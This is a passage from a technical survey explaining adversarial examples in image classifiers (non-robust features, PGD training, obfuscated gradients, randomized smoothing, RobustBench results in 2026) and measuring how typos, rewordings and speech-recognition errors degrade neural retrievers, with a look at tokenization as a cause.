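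There are two reasons to doubt that overfitting fully explains adversarial examples. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled the pixels before training, a standard step, even their best-performing classifier, with an error of only 1.2%, tilted by 95% of a right angle. Szegedy and colleagues had also pointed out that overfitting can hardly explain why adversarial examples transfer.

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested linearity more directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear within each one. Their algorithm finds every region that a straight line passes through. The line between an image and its FGSM version crossed many regions, whereas under the simplest version of the linear explanation both would lie in the same one. On one of the two datasets, lines in the FGSM direction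 crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of length as lines in random directions, although about a quarter of the FGSM lines showed no increase.

The researchers compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the way, because crossing many regions would hardly matter if the gradient stayed the same. The later gradients differed from the original by more than 250% on average, which rules out a network that is close to a single linear function around each image. This doesn't explain why FGSM still works, but the attack only needs the first gradient to point in a roughly harmful direction.

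Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer regions along the same lines, so they were more linear than ordinary networks. This can still be consistent with the theory that networks are too linear, because the theory also depends on steepness. If a linear function has small weights, small changes to its input barely change its output.

### Useful patterns that people cannot see

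*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the cause lies in the data. Images contain patterns that help predict the class but are too faint for people to notice. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that helps, so the network learns these too, and an attacker can reverse them with a small change to the image.

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. Let y be 1 for one class and −1 for the other. A feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, and robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image. Suppose that y · f(x) averages 0.5 and that the attacker can lower it by 0.8 on each image. The average falls to −0.3, so a feature that helped on ordinary images now points to the wrong class on average. They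 call this a useful, non-robust feature.

To show that such features exist, they built a training set whose labels look wrong to people:

1. Take an image, for example of a dog, and choose another class, for example "cat".
2. Change the image very slightly, until an ordinary classifier calls it a cat. To a person it is still a dog.
3. Store the changed image with the label "cat", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
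4. Train a new network on these images and labels, and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

In one version, they chose the new class at random for each image. In the other, they followed a fixed rule, so that every dog might become a cat. The accuracy on ordinary test images was as follows:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
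| Changed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet is a reduced version of a large photograph collection. Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, but the 43.7% is more impressive than that comparison suggests. A network that relied on visible shapes would have learned from this training set that dogs are cats, and would have got nearly every test image wrong. The network must therefore have learned to recognise real cats from the invisible changes.

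The researchers also rebuilt the training images so that they contained mainly the features used by an attack-resistant network. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way resisted attacks fairly well, even though its training included no adversarial examples. When they rebuilt the images from an ordinary network's features instead, a network trained on them was accurate but had almost no resistance.

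This account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two networks trained on similar data pick up similar faint patterns, so a change that reverses those patterns misleads both, often towards the same wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned the most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original network.

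The journal *Distill* invited other researchers to respond and published their replies in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). Two respondents, Goh and Nakkiran, were sceptical at first, but both reproduced the relabelling experiment. Nobody reported a failed attempt, and the dispute was about how to interpret the result.

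Some visible features might have slipped into the relabelled images along with the invisible ones. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh found that this explained a little of the accuracy when the labels were random, but found no sign of it when they followed the fixed rule. Wallace showed that a network can also learn to classify real images from another model's mistakes, or from its predictions on an unrelated dataset. The relabelling result may therefore be one case of a more general effect, in which wrong-looking labels pass on what the first model learned.

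Nakkiran raised a more serious difficulty by constructing adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. He also showed that adversarial examples can occur even when the data have no non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in a particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for other causes, so useful but fragile features are probably one major cause among several.

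Their account resembles boundary tilting. In a simplified mathematical model, they showed that a classifier is most vulnerable when the data vary much less in some directions than in others, and those are the directions in which Tanay and Griffin's boundaries tilt. The two accounts differ mainly on whether the patterns in these directions are accidents of the training set or also hold for new images. The relabelling experiment shows that at least some of them hold for new images.

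If adversarial examples exploit features that are useful but fragile, a network may lose accuracy when it gives those features up. The loss isn't inevitable, though. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) describes "contaminated" features, which are fragile only because a useful signal is mixed with something useless. A network could drop the useless part without losing accuracy.

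### Errors in noise and worst-case errors

Random noise does much less harm than a worst-case change of the same size, but the errors they cause are closely related. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) that a classifier that misclassifies even a few noisy copies of an image can be expected to misclassify some input very close to the original.

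The calculation is exact for a linear boundary. Suppose that each of an image's n numbers receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and that the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can push the image across. That part follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The distance from the image to the boundary is therefore

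d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is about 0.23 from the original image. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has n = 150,528 values, so the typical length of the noise is σ√n = 0.1 × 388, or about 39. The classifier gets 99% of these noisy images right, yet there is an error roughly 170 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy. Spreading a change of 0.23 evenly over the image would move each colour value by about 0.0006, less than a sixth of one brightness step in an 8-bit file.

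The boundaries of real networks aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors, then searched for the nearest error with a multi-step attack. Most results were close to the linear prediction. For example, adding noise with σ = 0.08 to a photograph of a panda made an ImageNet classifier label it "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. But when the attack could target any wrong class, it found an error at 0.024, so the formula indicates the scale of the problem but can miss the closest errors.

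A theorem also covers boundaries of any shape. If a classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For a given μ, errors are farthest away when the boundary is flat. The theorem applies only to the noisy copies, so for the clean image the link between errors in noise and nearby errors rests on the measurements.

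The formula helps explain why Goodfellow and colleagues got so little protection from training on random noise. Their FGSM attack moved each of 784 pixels by 0.25, a total length of 0.25 × 28 = 7. Even if noise training had reduced a linear classifier's errors to one per million noisy copies at the same noise level, the boundary would be only 4.75 × 0.25, or about 1.2, away. Ford and colleagues found that noise training does help against smaller attacks, though less than adversarial training.

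Both methods made results worse on images with simulated fog. On CIFAR-10 images with severely altered contrast, an ordinary classifier was right about 85% of the time and an adversarially trained one about 55%.

### Training against a multi-step attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described adversarial training as a contest between two optimisers:

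minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum is over all allowed changes δ

In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the allowed change that raises the loss L the most, and in the outer problem, the trainer adjusts the network's parameters θ to make that worst loss as small as possible. An ordinary training objective has no inner maximum, so it does not distinguish fragile features from robust ones. As Ilyas and colleagues point out, the adversarial objective penalises a network for relying on features that the attacker can reverse.

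Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, or PGD:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the image on every pixel.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Return any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value.
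5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

The network then trains on the resulting image. PGD is in effect FGSM in small steps, with the gradient recomputed after each one, so it can follow a loss that curves. This makes training slower, because with ten steps each training update needs eleven gradient computations instead of the usual one.

One-step training takes less compute, but it can fail because training can reduce the loss on FGSM examples either by making the network robust or by bending its loss surface so that the gradient at the original image points the attack in the wrong direction. Suppose an attack can change a single pixel by δ, up to 0.25 in either direction, and the loss is 0.10 at δ = 0. The loss rises gently to 0.12 at δ = −0.25. On the other side, it dips slightly and then climbs to 3 at δ = 0.15. FGSM follows the slope at 0, moves to −0.25 and finds a loss of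 0.12. The network then appears robust, although a small change in the other direction still fools it. A multi-step attack that starts from a random point on the climb will find the peak.

One-step training can work. *Fast is better than free* (2020) combined a single step with a random starting point. The resulting CIFAR-10 model classifies 43.21% of test images correctly under attack, according to RobustBench, a public ranking that tests defences with the same attacks. Mądry and colleagues' model scores 44.04%, though the two networks differ in size and design.

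### Defences that only appeared to work

A misleading gradient can also make tests of a defence unreliable. If an attack follows the gradient and fails, researchers may conclude that there are no adversarial examples nearby when the attack only failed to find them.

Some researchers proposed compressing every image with JPEG before classifying it, to remove small adversarial changes. Compression rounds numbers, so a tiny change to the input usually has no effect on the output. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and an ordinary gradient attack can't use it. The attacker can get around this by computing the gradient as if compression left the image unchanged, then checking the result on the complete system. If a defence resizes or pads images at random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

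Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used techniques like these on nine defences from that year's ICLR conference. Seven of the nine relied on gradients that were missing or misleading. They broke six of those seven completely and the seventh partly.

Ford and colleagues later tested several broken defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, on images with Gaussian noise. None did better than an undefended model. Ford and colleagues recommend this test for new defences because it is easy to run and doesn't rely on an attack that a defence could mislead. The test isn't conclusive, because they also found one adversarially trained digit classifier that had become more resistant to small changes without doing better on noisy images.

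Many failed defences are listed near the bottom of the CIFAR-10 ranking on RobustBench. One from the ICCV conference in 2019 has an accuracy of 89.16% on ordinary images and 0.28% under attack. Another, from ICLR 2020, scores 93.79% and 0.26%. A model with no defence scores 94.78% and 0%.

Even a good standard test can overestimate robustness. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of automatic attacks, and also lists the lowest accuracy achieved with other attacks. For a 2020 defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 18.50%, and a more persistent attack reduced it to 7.40%. The accuracy of a 2021 defence fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when the attackers added examples built against a related model. A reported robust accuracy is therefore only an upper limit on the model's accuracy under attack.

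### A guarantee from random noise

Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by proving that no attack within a certain distance can succeed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) set out the method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Instead of classifying an image once, the system classifies many copies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and returns the most common answer. Suppose that the most common class has a probability of at least p₁ and that every other class has a probability of at most p₂. The answer then stays the same for every change to the image with a length below

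R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 99% and p₂ = 1%, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.33 and −2.33, so R is 0.125 × 4.66, or about 0.58.

When p₂ = 1 − p₁, the formula simplifies to σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁), which is the distance to a flat boundary in Ford and colleagues' calculation. The two match because a flat boundary is the worst case for the averaged classifier. If an attacker moves the image a distance r straight towards such a boundary, the probability of the right class falls from p₁ to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − r/σ), reaching one half when r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁). No other boundary makes it fall faster. The proof makes no assumptions about the network, so it applies to networks of any size.

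In practice, the guarantee is limited because the system has to estimate the probabilities from a sample and allow for sampling error. If all of 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, one can be 99.9% confident that p₁ is at least 0.99993. This gives a radius of about 3.8σ, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25, which is the largest that a sample of this size can certify. More noise would extend the radius, but it also makes the images harder to classify. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on noise with σ = 0.15, and it correctly classified only 77.5% of new images with the same noise.

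A length of 0.58 is also a small limit when an attacker can change every pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the guarantee covers changes of up to 0.58 / √3,072, or about 0.01, to all of them at once. That is 2.7 brightness steps, whereas the main RobustBench test allows 8. The formula also doesn't carry over directly to typed queries, because Gaussian noise can't be added to letters, so text needs its own guarantees.

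### Image robustness in 2026

In April 2026, the best model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking classified 93.68% of ordinary test images correctly, and 73.71% when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. An ordinary model scores 0% under attack, so adversarial training has produced a large and well-tested improvement, and about 30 points of it have come since Mądry and colleagues' model. But the attack still succeeds on about one in five of the images that the best model would otherwise get right, and all of the top ten entries date from 2024 or earlier.

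The loss of accuracy on ordinary images is now small on CIFAR-10. The best model is 1.1 points less accurate than the undefended one, compared with 7.6 points for Mądry and colleagues' model. Two entries that combine a robust network with an ordinary one score above 95% on ordinary images and 68% to 70% under attack. This suggests that networks can give up most fragile features with little loss of accuracy, at least when they have enough data. The best model used 300 million additional synthetic images in training, while CIFAR-10 itself has 50,000 training images.

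Results are much worse when there are more classes. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the leading entry on RobustBench correctly classifies 75.22% of ordinary images and 42.66% of images under attack.

Accidental damage, such as blur and noise, is a far easier problem. The top model in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking for common corruptions scores 92.78% on corrupted images and 96.56% on clean ones.

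The model that performs best under attack comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues. They varied the size of the network and the amount and quality of the training data, and fitted curves to the results. They predict from these curves that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will keep rising slowly and level off at around 90%, and that improving much on their own model would take an impractical amount of computing.

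Part of the remaining gap may be due to flaws in the test. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered images that had fooled their model and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some attacks had changed the images so much that the original label no longer fit. A change of 8/255 per pixel can evidently alter what such a small picture shows. A perfect score would then be the wrong target, but a model at 73.71% is still well below the estimated human accuracy.

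Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that a decade of research has made slow progress even on small changes to images, which they regard as a toy problem, and that weak testing has often held it back. They expect language models to be harder still, because researchers can state exactly which changes an attacker may make to an image and check whether the answer is wrong, but with open-ended text they can disagree about both which attacks to allow and what counts as a failure.

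## How much do typos harm neural retrieval?

Researchers usually measure the harm by running each query twice, first with correct spelling and then with a typo added by a program. The relevant passages are the same both times, so a drop in the score comes from the typo. Because the program picks its changes at random, these tests estimate the average harm from accidental typos, not the worst case.

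### One typo per query

Zhuang and Zuccon used five typo generators, each producing a type of typo common in real searches. They applied each generator to the MS MARCO development queries, changing one word of more than three letters per query. For each generator, the table shows a possible alteration of "search typo" and the dense retriever's MRR@10 on the altered queries.

| Generator | Example | Dense retriever's MRR@10 |
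|---|---|---|
| None | search typo | 0.296 |
| Insert a random letter | search tyapo | 0.140 |
| Delete a letter | search tpo | 0.154 |
| Replace a letter with a random one | search type | 0.137 |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | search tyop | 0.137 |
| Replace a letter with one next to it on the keyboard | search typi | 0.137 |

The kind of typo made little difference, although a missing letter did slightly less harm than the others. Replacing a letter can produce another real word, such as "type", so a spell checker may miss the error.

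Averaged over the five generators, MRR@10 changed as follows for the three systems in the test:

| System | Correct spelling | One typo | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.187 | 0.120 | 36% |
| Dense retriever | 0.296 | 0.141 | 52% |
| Re-ranker | 0.379 | 0.250 | 34% |

These results are for models from 2021 with standard training, and some newer retrievers lose much less. A single typo removed most of the dense retriever's lead over BM25, which shrank from 0.109 to 0.021. The dense retriever also did worse on misspelled queries than BM25 did on correctly spelled ones.

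With a typo in the query, the dense retriever's recall at 1,000 fell from 0.940 to 0.712. Most MS MARCO queries have only one relevant passage, so for about 23 queries in 100, the typo pushed that passage out of the first 1,000 results. BM25's recall fell from 0.857 to 0.696, which left the two systems almost level.

The re-ranker seems to tolerate typos better than the dense retriever, but it re-ranked the dense retriever's results, and typos had already reduced their recall by 24%. If the re-ranker had ordered the remaining passages as well as before, its score would have fallen by about the same share, from 0.379 to 0.287. It fell to 0.250, so by this rough estimate about 70% of the re-ranker's loss came from the retriever. The estimate assumes that the missing passages would otherwise have ranked about as high as the rest.

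The effect of typos also varied widely between queries, which the averages don't show. The worst losses often came from typos in words essential to the query's meaning. For about 300 queries, the relevant passage ranked higher with the typo than without it, usually because the typo was in an unimportant word, such as a stopword (a very common word like "what" or "does").

In a follow-up, *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers*, Zhuang and Zuccon (2022) left stopwords unchanged and averaged the results over ten misspelled versions of each query. BM25's score fell to 0.095, a loss of 49% instead of 36%. The loss was probably larger because BM25 gives common words little weight, so a typo in one of them hardly matters. A new dense retriever with standard training fell from 0.325 to 0.136, a loss of 58%.

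The follow-up shows that some dense retrievers are less sensitive to typos than BM25, although the 2021 results had suggested that dense retrievers are more sensitive. ANCE, which trains on irrelevant passages that an earlier version of itself ranked too high, lost 39%, and TCT-ColBERTv2, which learns from a stronger ranking model, lost 44%. Both losses are large but smaller than BM25's. All the dense retrievers scored higher than BM25 on the misspelled queries.

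In *Towards Robust Dense Retrieval via Local Ranking Alignment*, a separate group (Chen, Luo and colleagues) found nearly the same loss for a standard dense retriever. They trained their own BERT-based model and used a different set of misspellings, including the errors a scanner makes when it misreads a printed letter. MRR@10 fell 52%, from 0.324 to 0.155.

### Other ways of rewording a query

People who want to know the same thing often type different queries, and most of the differences aren't typos. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval Pipelines with Query Variation Generators*, Penha, Câmara and Hauff (2022) used a collection in which crowd workers had read a short description of what somebody wanted to find out and written a query for it. They wrote about 58 different queries on average for each of 100 topics. The researchers compared pairs of these queries and categorized the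 differences. Just over half of the differences left the meaning unchanged, because people had reordered the words, paraphrased the query or switched between a full question and keywords.

Penha and colleagues then wrote ten programs that make such changes or add typos, and tested seven ranking systems on the 43 TREC queries and 200 ANTIQUE questions. They checked the reworded queries by hand and kept only those with the same meaning as the original. On these queries, the systems lost about 20% of their nDCG@10 on average.

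Typos did the most harm. On the TREC queries, they lowered the seven systems' nDCG@10 by an average of 0.25 points, while changing the word order lowered it by less than 0.01. A BERT re-ranker that scored 0.645 on the original queries scored between 0.328 and 0.416 with typos, depending on how the typos were generated. It scored 0.635 with two words swapped and 0.639 without stopwords.

The effect on a single query can differ greatly from the average. Changing "right pelvic pain causes" to "causes pelvic pain right" cut the BERT re-ranker's score for that query by 46%, though one example is weak evidence about word order in general. Misspelling the name in "what is theraderm used for" as "thrraderm", which changed the only informative word in the query, cut the score to zero.

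Penha and colleagues also checked whether some of the losses arose because BM25, which supplied the re-rankers' candidates, missed relevant passages. When they gave BM25 the original query and the re-ranker the altered one, the average loss fell from about 20% to about 9%. So roughly half of the loss arose before re-ranking, but the re-rankers were sensitive to the changes too.

The other possible explanation, that the altered queries retrieved good passages nobody had judged, can't explain the losses. The standard scoring method counts unjudged passages as irrelevant, so such passages would make the results look worse than they were. But the top ten results for the altered queries contained slightly more judged passages than those for the original queries.

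Chen and colleagues applied eight kinds of change to the MS MARCO queries, and their standard dense retriever lost 19% of its MRR@10 on average. Extra punctuation at the end of the query reduced MRR@10 by only 1%. Translating the query into German and back reduced it by 21%, and misspelling reduced it by more than twice as much.

The evidence on synonyms is weaker because programs are bad at choosing them. One of Penha and colleagues' programs looked up synonyms in WordNet, a dictionary database, and only 37% of its TREC queries passed the manual check. Another picked words with similar vectors, and 63% passed. One rejected query was "what is blackness energy", made from "what is dark energy", and a retriever that returns different passages for it is not making a mistake.

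Hagen and colleagues repeated the study with the original code and confirmed the losses from typos. Synonyms again lowered the scores on ANTIQUE, but their effect on the TREC queries was much smaller than before and no longer statistically significant. The original study had reported that WordNet synonyms reduced the score of a re-ranker built on the language model T5 from 0.70 to 0.55 on these queries. In the repeat, the same model scored 0.71 with the same synonyms.

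The original figure also looks too low given how few queries were changed. Only 16 of the 43 queries had a valid WordNet synonym, so the other 27 were unchanged. To reduce the overall average by 0.155, those 16 queries would have had to lose an average of about 0.42 points, which is more than the average loss from any of the typo generators.

Hagen and colleagues also found a mistake in the ANTIQUE experiment, where the BERT re-ranker had trained on some of the test questions. After they corrected this, the re-ranker's score on the original questions fell from 0.42 to 0.29. Typos still reduced the corrected score by about a third, to between 0.18 and 0.19.

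### How newer retrievers compare

Hagen and colleagues extended the test to some of the best models available at the time. E5-Mistral, built on a language model with about seven billion parameters, lost only 9% of its nDCG@10 to typos on both the TREC and ANTIQUE queries, averaged over three generators. AnglE, a much smaller model, lost about 20% on TREC and 16% on ANTIQUE. Ada v2, a commercial model from OpenAI, lost 14% and 16%.

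These losses are probably smaller than they would be in a complete search system. The models only reordered 1,000 candidates that another system had retrieved with the correctly spelled query, so a typo could not remove the relevant passage from the list. Removing only the stopwords sometimes hurt more than adding typos. On ANTIQUE, it lowered Ada v2's score from 0.37 to 0.28, while typos lowered it to about 0.31. People who type keywords instead of full questions may therefore get worse results from this model than people who make a spelling mistake.

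Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, had eight dense retrievers search the whole collection with altered queries. They used four datasets: MS MARCO, Natural Questions (Google searches with answers in Wikipedia), HotpotQA (questions that require information from more than one passage) and FiQA (questions about finance). They altered the queries in five ways: misspelling a word, swapping two words, replacing a word with a synonym, paraphrasing the query and removing stopwords. They repeated each test with five random seeds so that the results depended less on which words happened to be changed.

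The typos followed Zhuang and Zuccon's method, with one altered word per query. On MS MARCO, the results were as follows, with nDCG@10 on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Retriever | Score with correct spelling | Loss from one typo | Approximate score with the typo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 40.7 | 42% | 24 |
| BGE-M3 | 38.4 | 17% | 32 |
| Qwen3, Linq and GTE | 43.7 to 46.0 | 6% to 12% | 38 to 43 |
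| DIVER and ReasonEmbed | 31.4 to 32.3 | 27% | 23 to 24 |

The last column is derived from the other two. Contriever is a BERT-style model from 2022, and BGE-M3 is a larger model of the same general type. Qwen3, Linq and GTE are general-purpose retrievers built on language models with seven or eight billion parameters. With a typo in every query, these three scored about as well as the two older models did without typos.

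Building a retriever on a large language model does not guarantee this tolerance, however. DIVER and ReasonEmbed are also built on language models, but they lost more than BGE-M3 did. Their developers trained them for queries that require reasoning, such as finding the theorem needed to solve a problem. ReasonEmbed starts from a Qwen3 model of the same size as the general-purpose Qwen3 retriever, so the difference between those two probably comes from their later training.

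Contriever's 42% isn't directly comparable with the 52% from 2021, because a small drop in rank lowers nDCG@10 less than it lowers MRR@10. If the only relevant passage moves from rank 1 to rank 2, the reciprocal rank falls by 50% and nDCG@10 by 37%. The comparison between Contriever and the newer models is safer, because Li and colleagues tested them all on the same queries with the same measure.

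The loss also depends on the dataset. On Natural Questions, Contriever lost about 24% instead of 42%, and the gap between it and the other retrievers was smaller. One likely reason is query length, which averages nine words in Natural Questions and six in MS MARCO. A longer query gives the model more correctly spelled words to use. Li and colleagues suggest that query length also explains why paraphrasing did less harm on HotpotQA, where queries average almost 18 words. The retrievers lost only about 3% there, compared with 13% to 20% on MS MARCO.

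Synonyms now appear to hurt the best retrievers more than typos do, though some of the measured loss probably comes from bad synonyms. Replacing one word with a synonym lowered performance on MS MARCO by 22% to 27%, with little difference between old and new models. But Li and colleagues generated the synonyms with the same two methods that had produced many invalid queries in Penha and colleagues' study, and they altered thousands of queries, too many to check by hand. In their own example, "when did the apple iphone se come out" becomes "when did the apple iphone se arriving out".

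Swapping two words or removing stopwords usually did less harm than typos, but BGE-M3 lost about 20% to stopword removal on Natural Questions, more than it lost to typos on MS MARCO. The older models weren't always the weakest: Contriever lost only about 3% to word swaps on Natural Questions, less than several of the retrievers built on language models.

The harm to a search service depends on how many of its queries contain typos. If one query in ten does, which is at the low end of estimates for real searches, the MS MARCO losses would reduce Contriever's average score over all queries by about 4% and the general-purpose retrievers' by about 1%. A service that tracks only its overall average could easily miss the problem, because only the people who mistyped get worse results.

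### Real typos and misheard questions

Programs that generate typos choose a word and a letter at random, while people tend to make mistakes in particular places, such as long words and unfamiliar names. To find out whether this matters, Zhuang and Zuccon (2022) took 60 real misspelled queries from the search log of AOL, an internet provider. Other researchers had already written corrected versions of these queries. Zhuang and Zuccon ran both versions through seven retrieval systems and judged the relevance of every passage that appeared in any system's top ten, about 64 passages per query.

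The table compares the results with those for synthetic typos in two sets of TREC queries. The dense retriever is the same standard model throughout, and the scores are nDCG@10.

| Queries | BM25 | Loss | Dense retriever | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2019, synthetic typos | 0.497 to 0.256 | 48% | 0.608 to 0.298 | 51% |
| TREC 2020, synthetic typos | 0.487 to 0.291 | 40% | 0.633 to 0.323 | 49% |
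| AOL, real typos | 0.527 to 0.212 | 60% | 0.722 to 0.283 | 61% |

Real typos did at least as much harm as synthetic ones, so the synthetic tests don't seem to exaggerate the problem. They may understate it if people are most likely to misspell the rare words that a query depends on. But the evidence is limited, because there are only 60 real typos and they occur in different queries from the synthetic ones. The researchers also picked equal numbers of insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps, which is unlikely to match how often people make each kind of mistake. Li and colleagues used only synthetic typos, so we can't tell from their results whether the newest retrievers do as well on real ones.

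All of these experiments use English queries, and Zhuang and Zuccon point out that realistic typos depend on the language. For example, many people type Chinese by entering the pronunciation and choosing from a list of characters, so a typical mistake is a wrong character that sounds the same. A generator that swaps neighbouring letters can't produce this kind of mistake, and the losses measured in English may not apply to other languages.

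Speech recognition is another natural source of errors, since voice assistants turn spoken questions into text before they search. For *On the Impact of Speech Recognition Errors in Passage Retrieval*, Sidiropoulos, Vakulenko and Kanoulas (2022) had a speech synthesiser read questions aloud and a speech recogniser transcribe them. The recogniser often replaced a word with another real word, as when it turned "reading football club" into "retting football club".

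On MS MARCO, speech recognition errors reduced a dense retriever's MRR@10 from 0.287 to 0.121 (a 58% loss) and BM25's from 0.187 to 0.070 (63%). Most of the losses from typos were a little smaller, but the typo generators changed only one word per query. The speech recogniser had a word error rate of 34%, or about two words in a six-word query. Voice assistants with more accurate speech recognition should lose less.

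Human voices hurt retrieval even more than synthetic ones. Four people recorded 700 of the Natural Questions between them for Sidiropoulos and colleagues. The dense retriever's first five passages contained the correct answer for 39% of the questions when a synthetic American voice read them and for 17% when the people did. All four people were non-native speakers, with French, Greek, Indian and Russian accents, so the result may not hold for human speech in general.

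Accent made a difference with synthetic voices too. Another retriever, trained on transcription errors from the American voice, found the answer for 55% of questions in that voice, 54% in an Australian one and 46% in an Indian one.

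## Why does one wrong letter change the results so much?

BERT-based retrievers process text as word pieces rather than letters, and one wrong letter can change several pieces at once. Much of the damage from a typo seems to come from this change, although giving the model letters instead of word pieces repairs only a small part of the damage.

### From a misspelled word to a new ranking

Zhuang and Zuccon use the example of "information" misspelled as "infromation". The error passes through a dense retriever in five steps:

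1. The tokenizer looks for the word in a fixed vocabulary of word pieces. "Information" has its own entry, so it stays whole. "Infromation" has none, so the tokenizer cuts it into "in", "fr", "oma" and "tion".
2. The model fetches a stored vector, the input embedding, for each piece. The correct spelling supplies one vector, and the misspelling supplies four different ones. Any later words in the query also move three places along, which changes the vectors that mark their positions.
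3. The layers of the encoder repeatedly mix information between the pieces, so the error also affects how the model represents the correctly spelled words.
4. The encoder produces a single vector for the whole query, and this vector now points in a different direction.
5. The retriever compares the new query vector with the stored passage vectors, which have not changed, and other passages may now score higher than the relevant one.

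The stored vectors don't record spelling. "Information" and "fr" are separate entries in the model's vocabulary, and the model can learn how they relate only from the texts in which they occur. If nearly all its training queries are spelled correctly, as they are in MS MARCO, it has few misspellings to learn from.

Some typos replace a single piece with another. "Apple" and "apply" are each one entry in the tokenizer's vocabulary, so if someone types "apply" instead of "apple", the model receives an ordinary query about something else. Other typos leave the original pieces intact. *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas, 2022) gives the example of "robustnessd", which becomes "robust", "ness" and "d". The first two pieces are the same as for "robustness", so the model has a good chance of recovering the meaning.

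### How much the word pieces explain

To test whether the tokenizer was responsible, Zhuang and Zuccon put one typo into each MS MARCO development query, repeated this ten times, and counted how many pieces differed from those of the original query. Every typo changed at least one piece. About 12% changed one, 42% changed two, 35% changed three and 12% changed four or more. The original queries average seven pieces, so a typical typo changes roughly a third of what the model receives.

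The more pieces a typo changed, the less similar the two query vectors were and the more MRR@10 fell. The losses were already large when only one piece differed. This pattern fits the tokenizer explanation but doesn't prove it, because a typo in a long, unusual word may change more pieces and also damage a more important part of the query.

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, compared misspelling a word with leaving it out. Across five families of tokenizer, changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a word altered only 1.0 to 1.7. They also tested nine embedding models on SciFact, a retrieval test with scientific texts. The models kept 56% to 77% of their nDCG@10 when 10% of the characters in the queries were replaced, and 92% to 97% when 10% of the words were deleted. Comparing equal percentages exaggerates the difference, because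 text has several times as many characters as words. Replacing 10% of the characters in a 40-character query introduces four wrong letters, far more than a single typo.

The models differed much more in their response to wrong characters than to missing words, and the tokenizer seems to be one reason. In a test of sentence similarity, the spread between the nine models under character noise was 14.2% of their average. Among models with the same tokenizer, the spread was 5.6% in one group and 8.6% in another. The models in each group also have other things in common, so the tokenizer may not be the only cause.

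However, the number of changed pieces doesn't fully predict the damage. GTR-T5's tokenizer changed the most pieces under character noise of any that Tao and colleagues measured, yet GTR-T5's score fell the most slowly of the nine models. When they compared edits that changed the same number of pieces, deleting words moved a text's vector about three times as far as changing characters. The fragments of a misspelled word evidently still carry some of its meaning.

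The size of the pieces a tokenizer produces may also matter. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers in language models, found that tokenizers that keep whole words as single pieces tend to be more vulnerable to typos. A tokenizer that cuts words into small pieces is more likely to cut a misspelled word in much the same way as the correct one.

### Models that read characters

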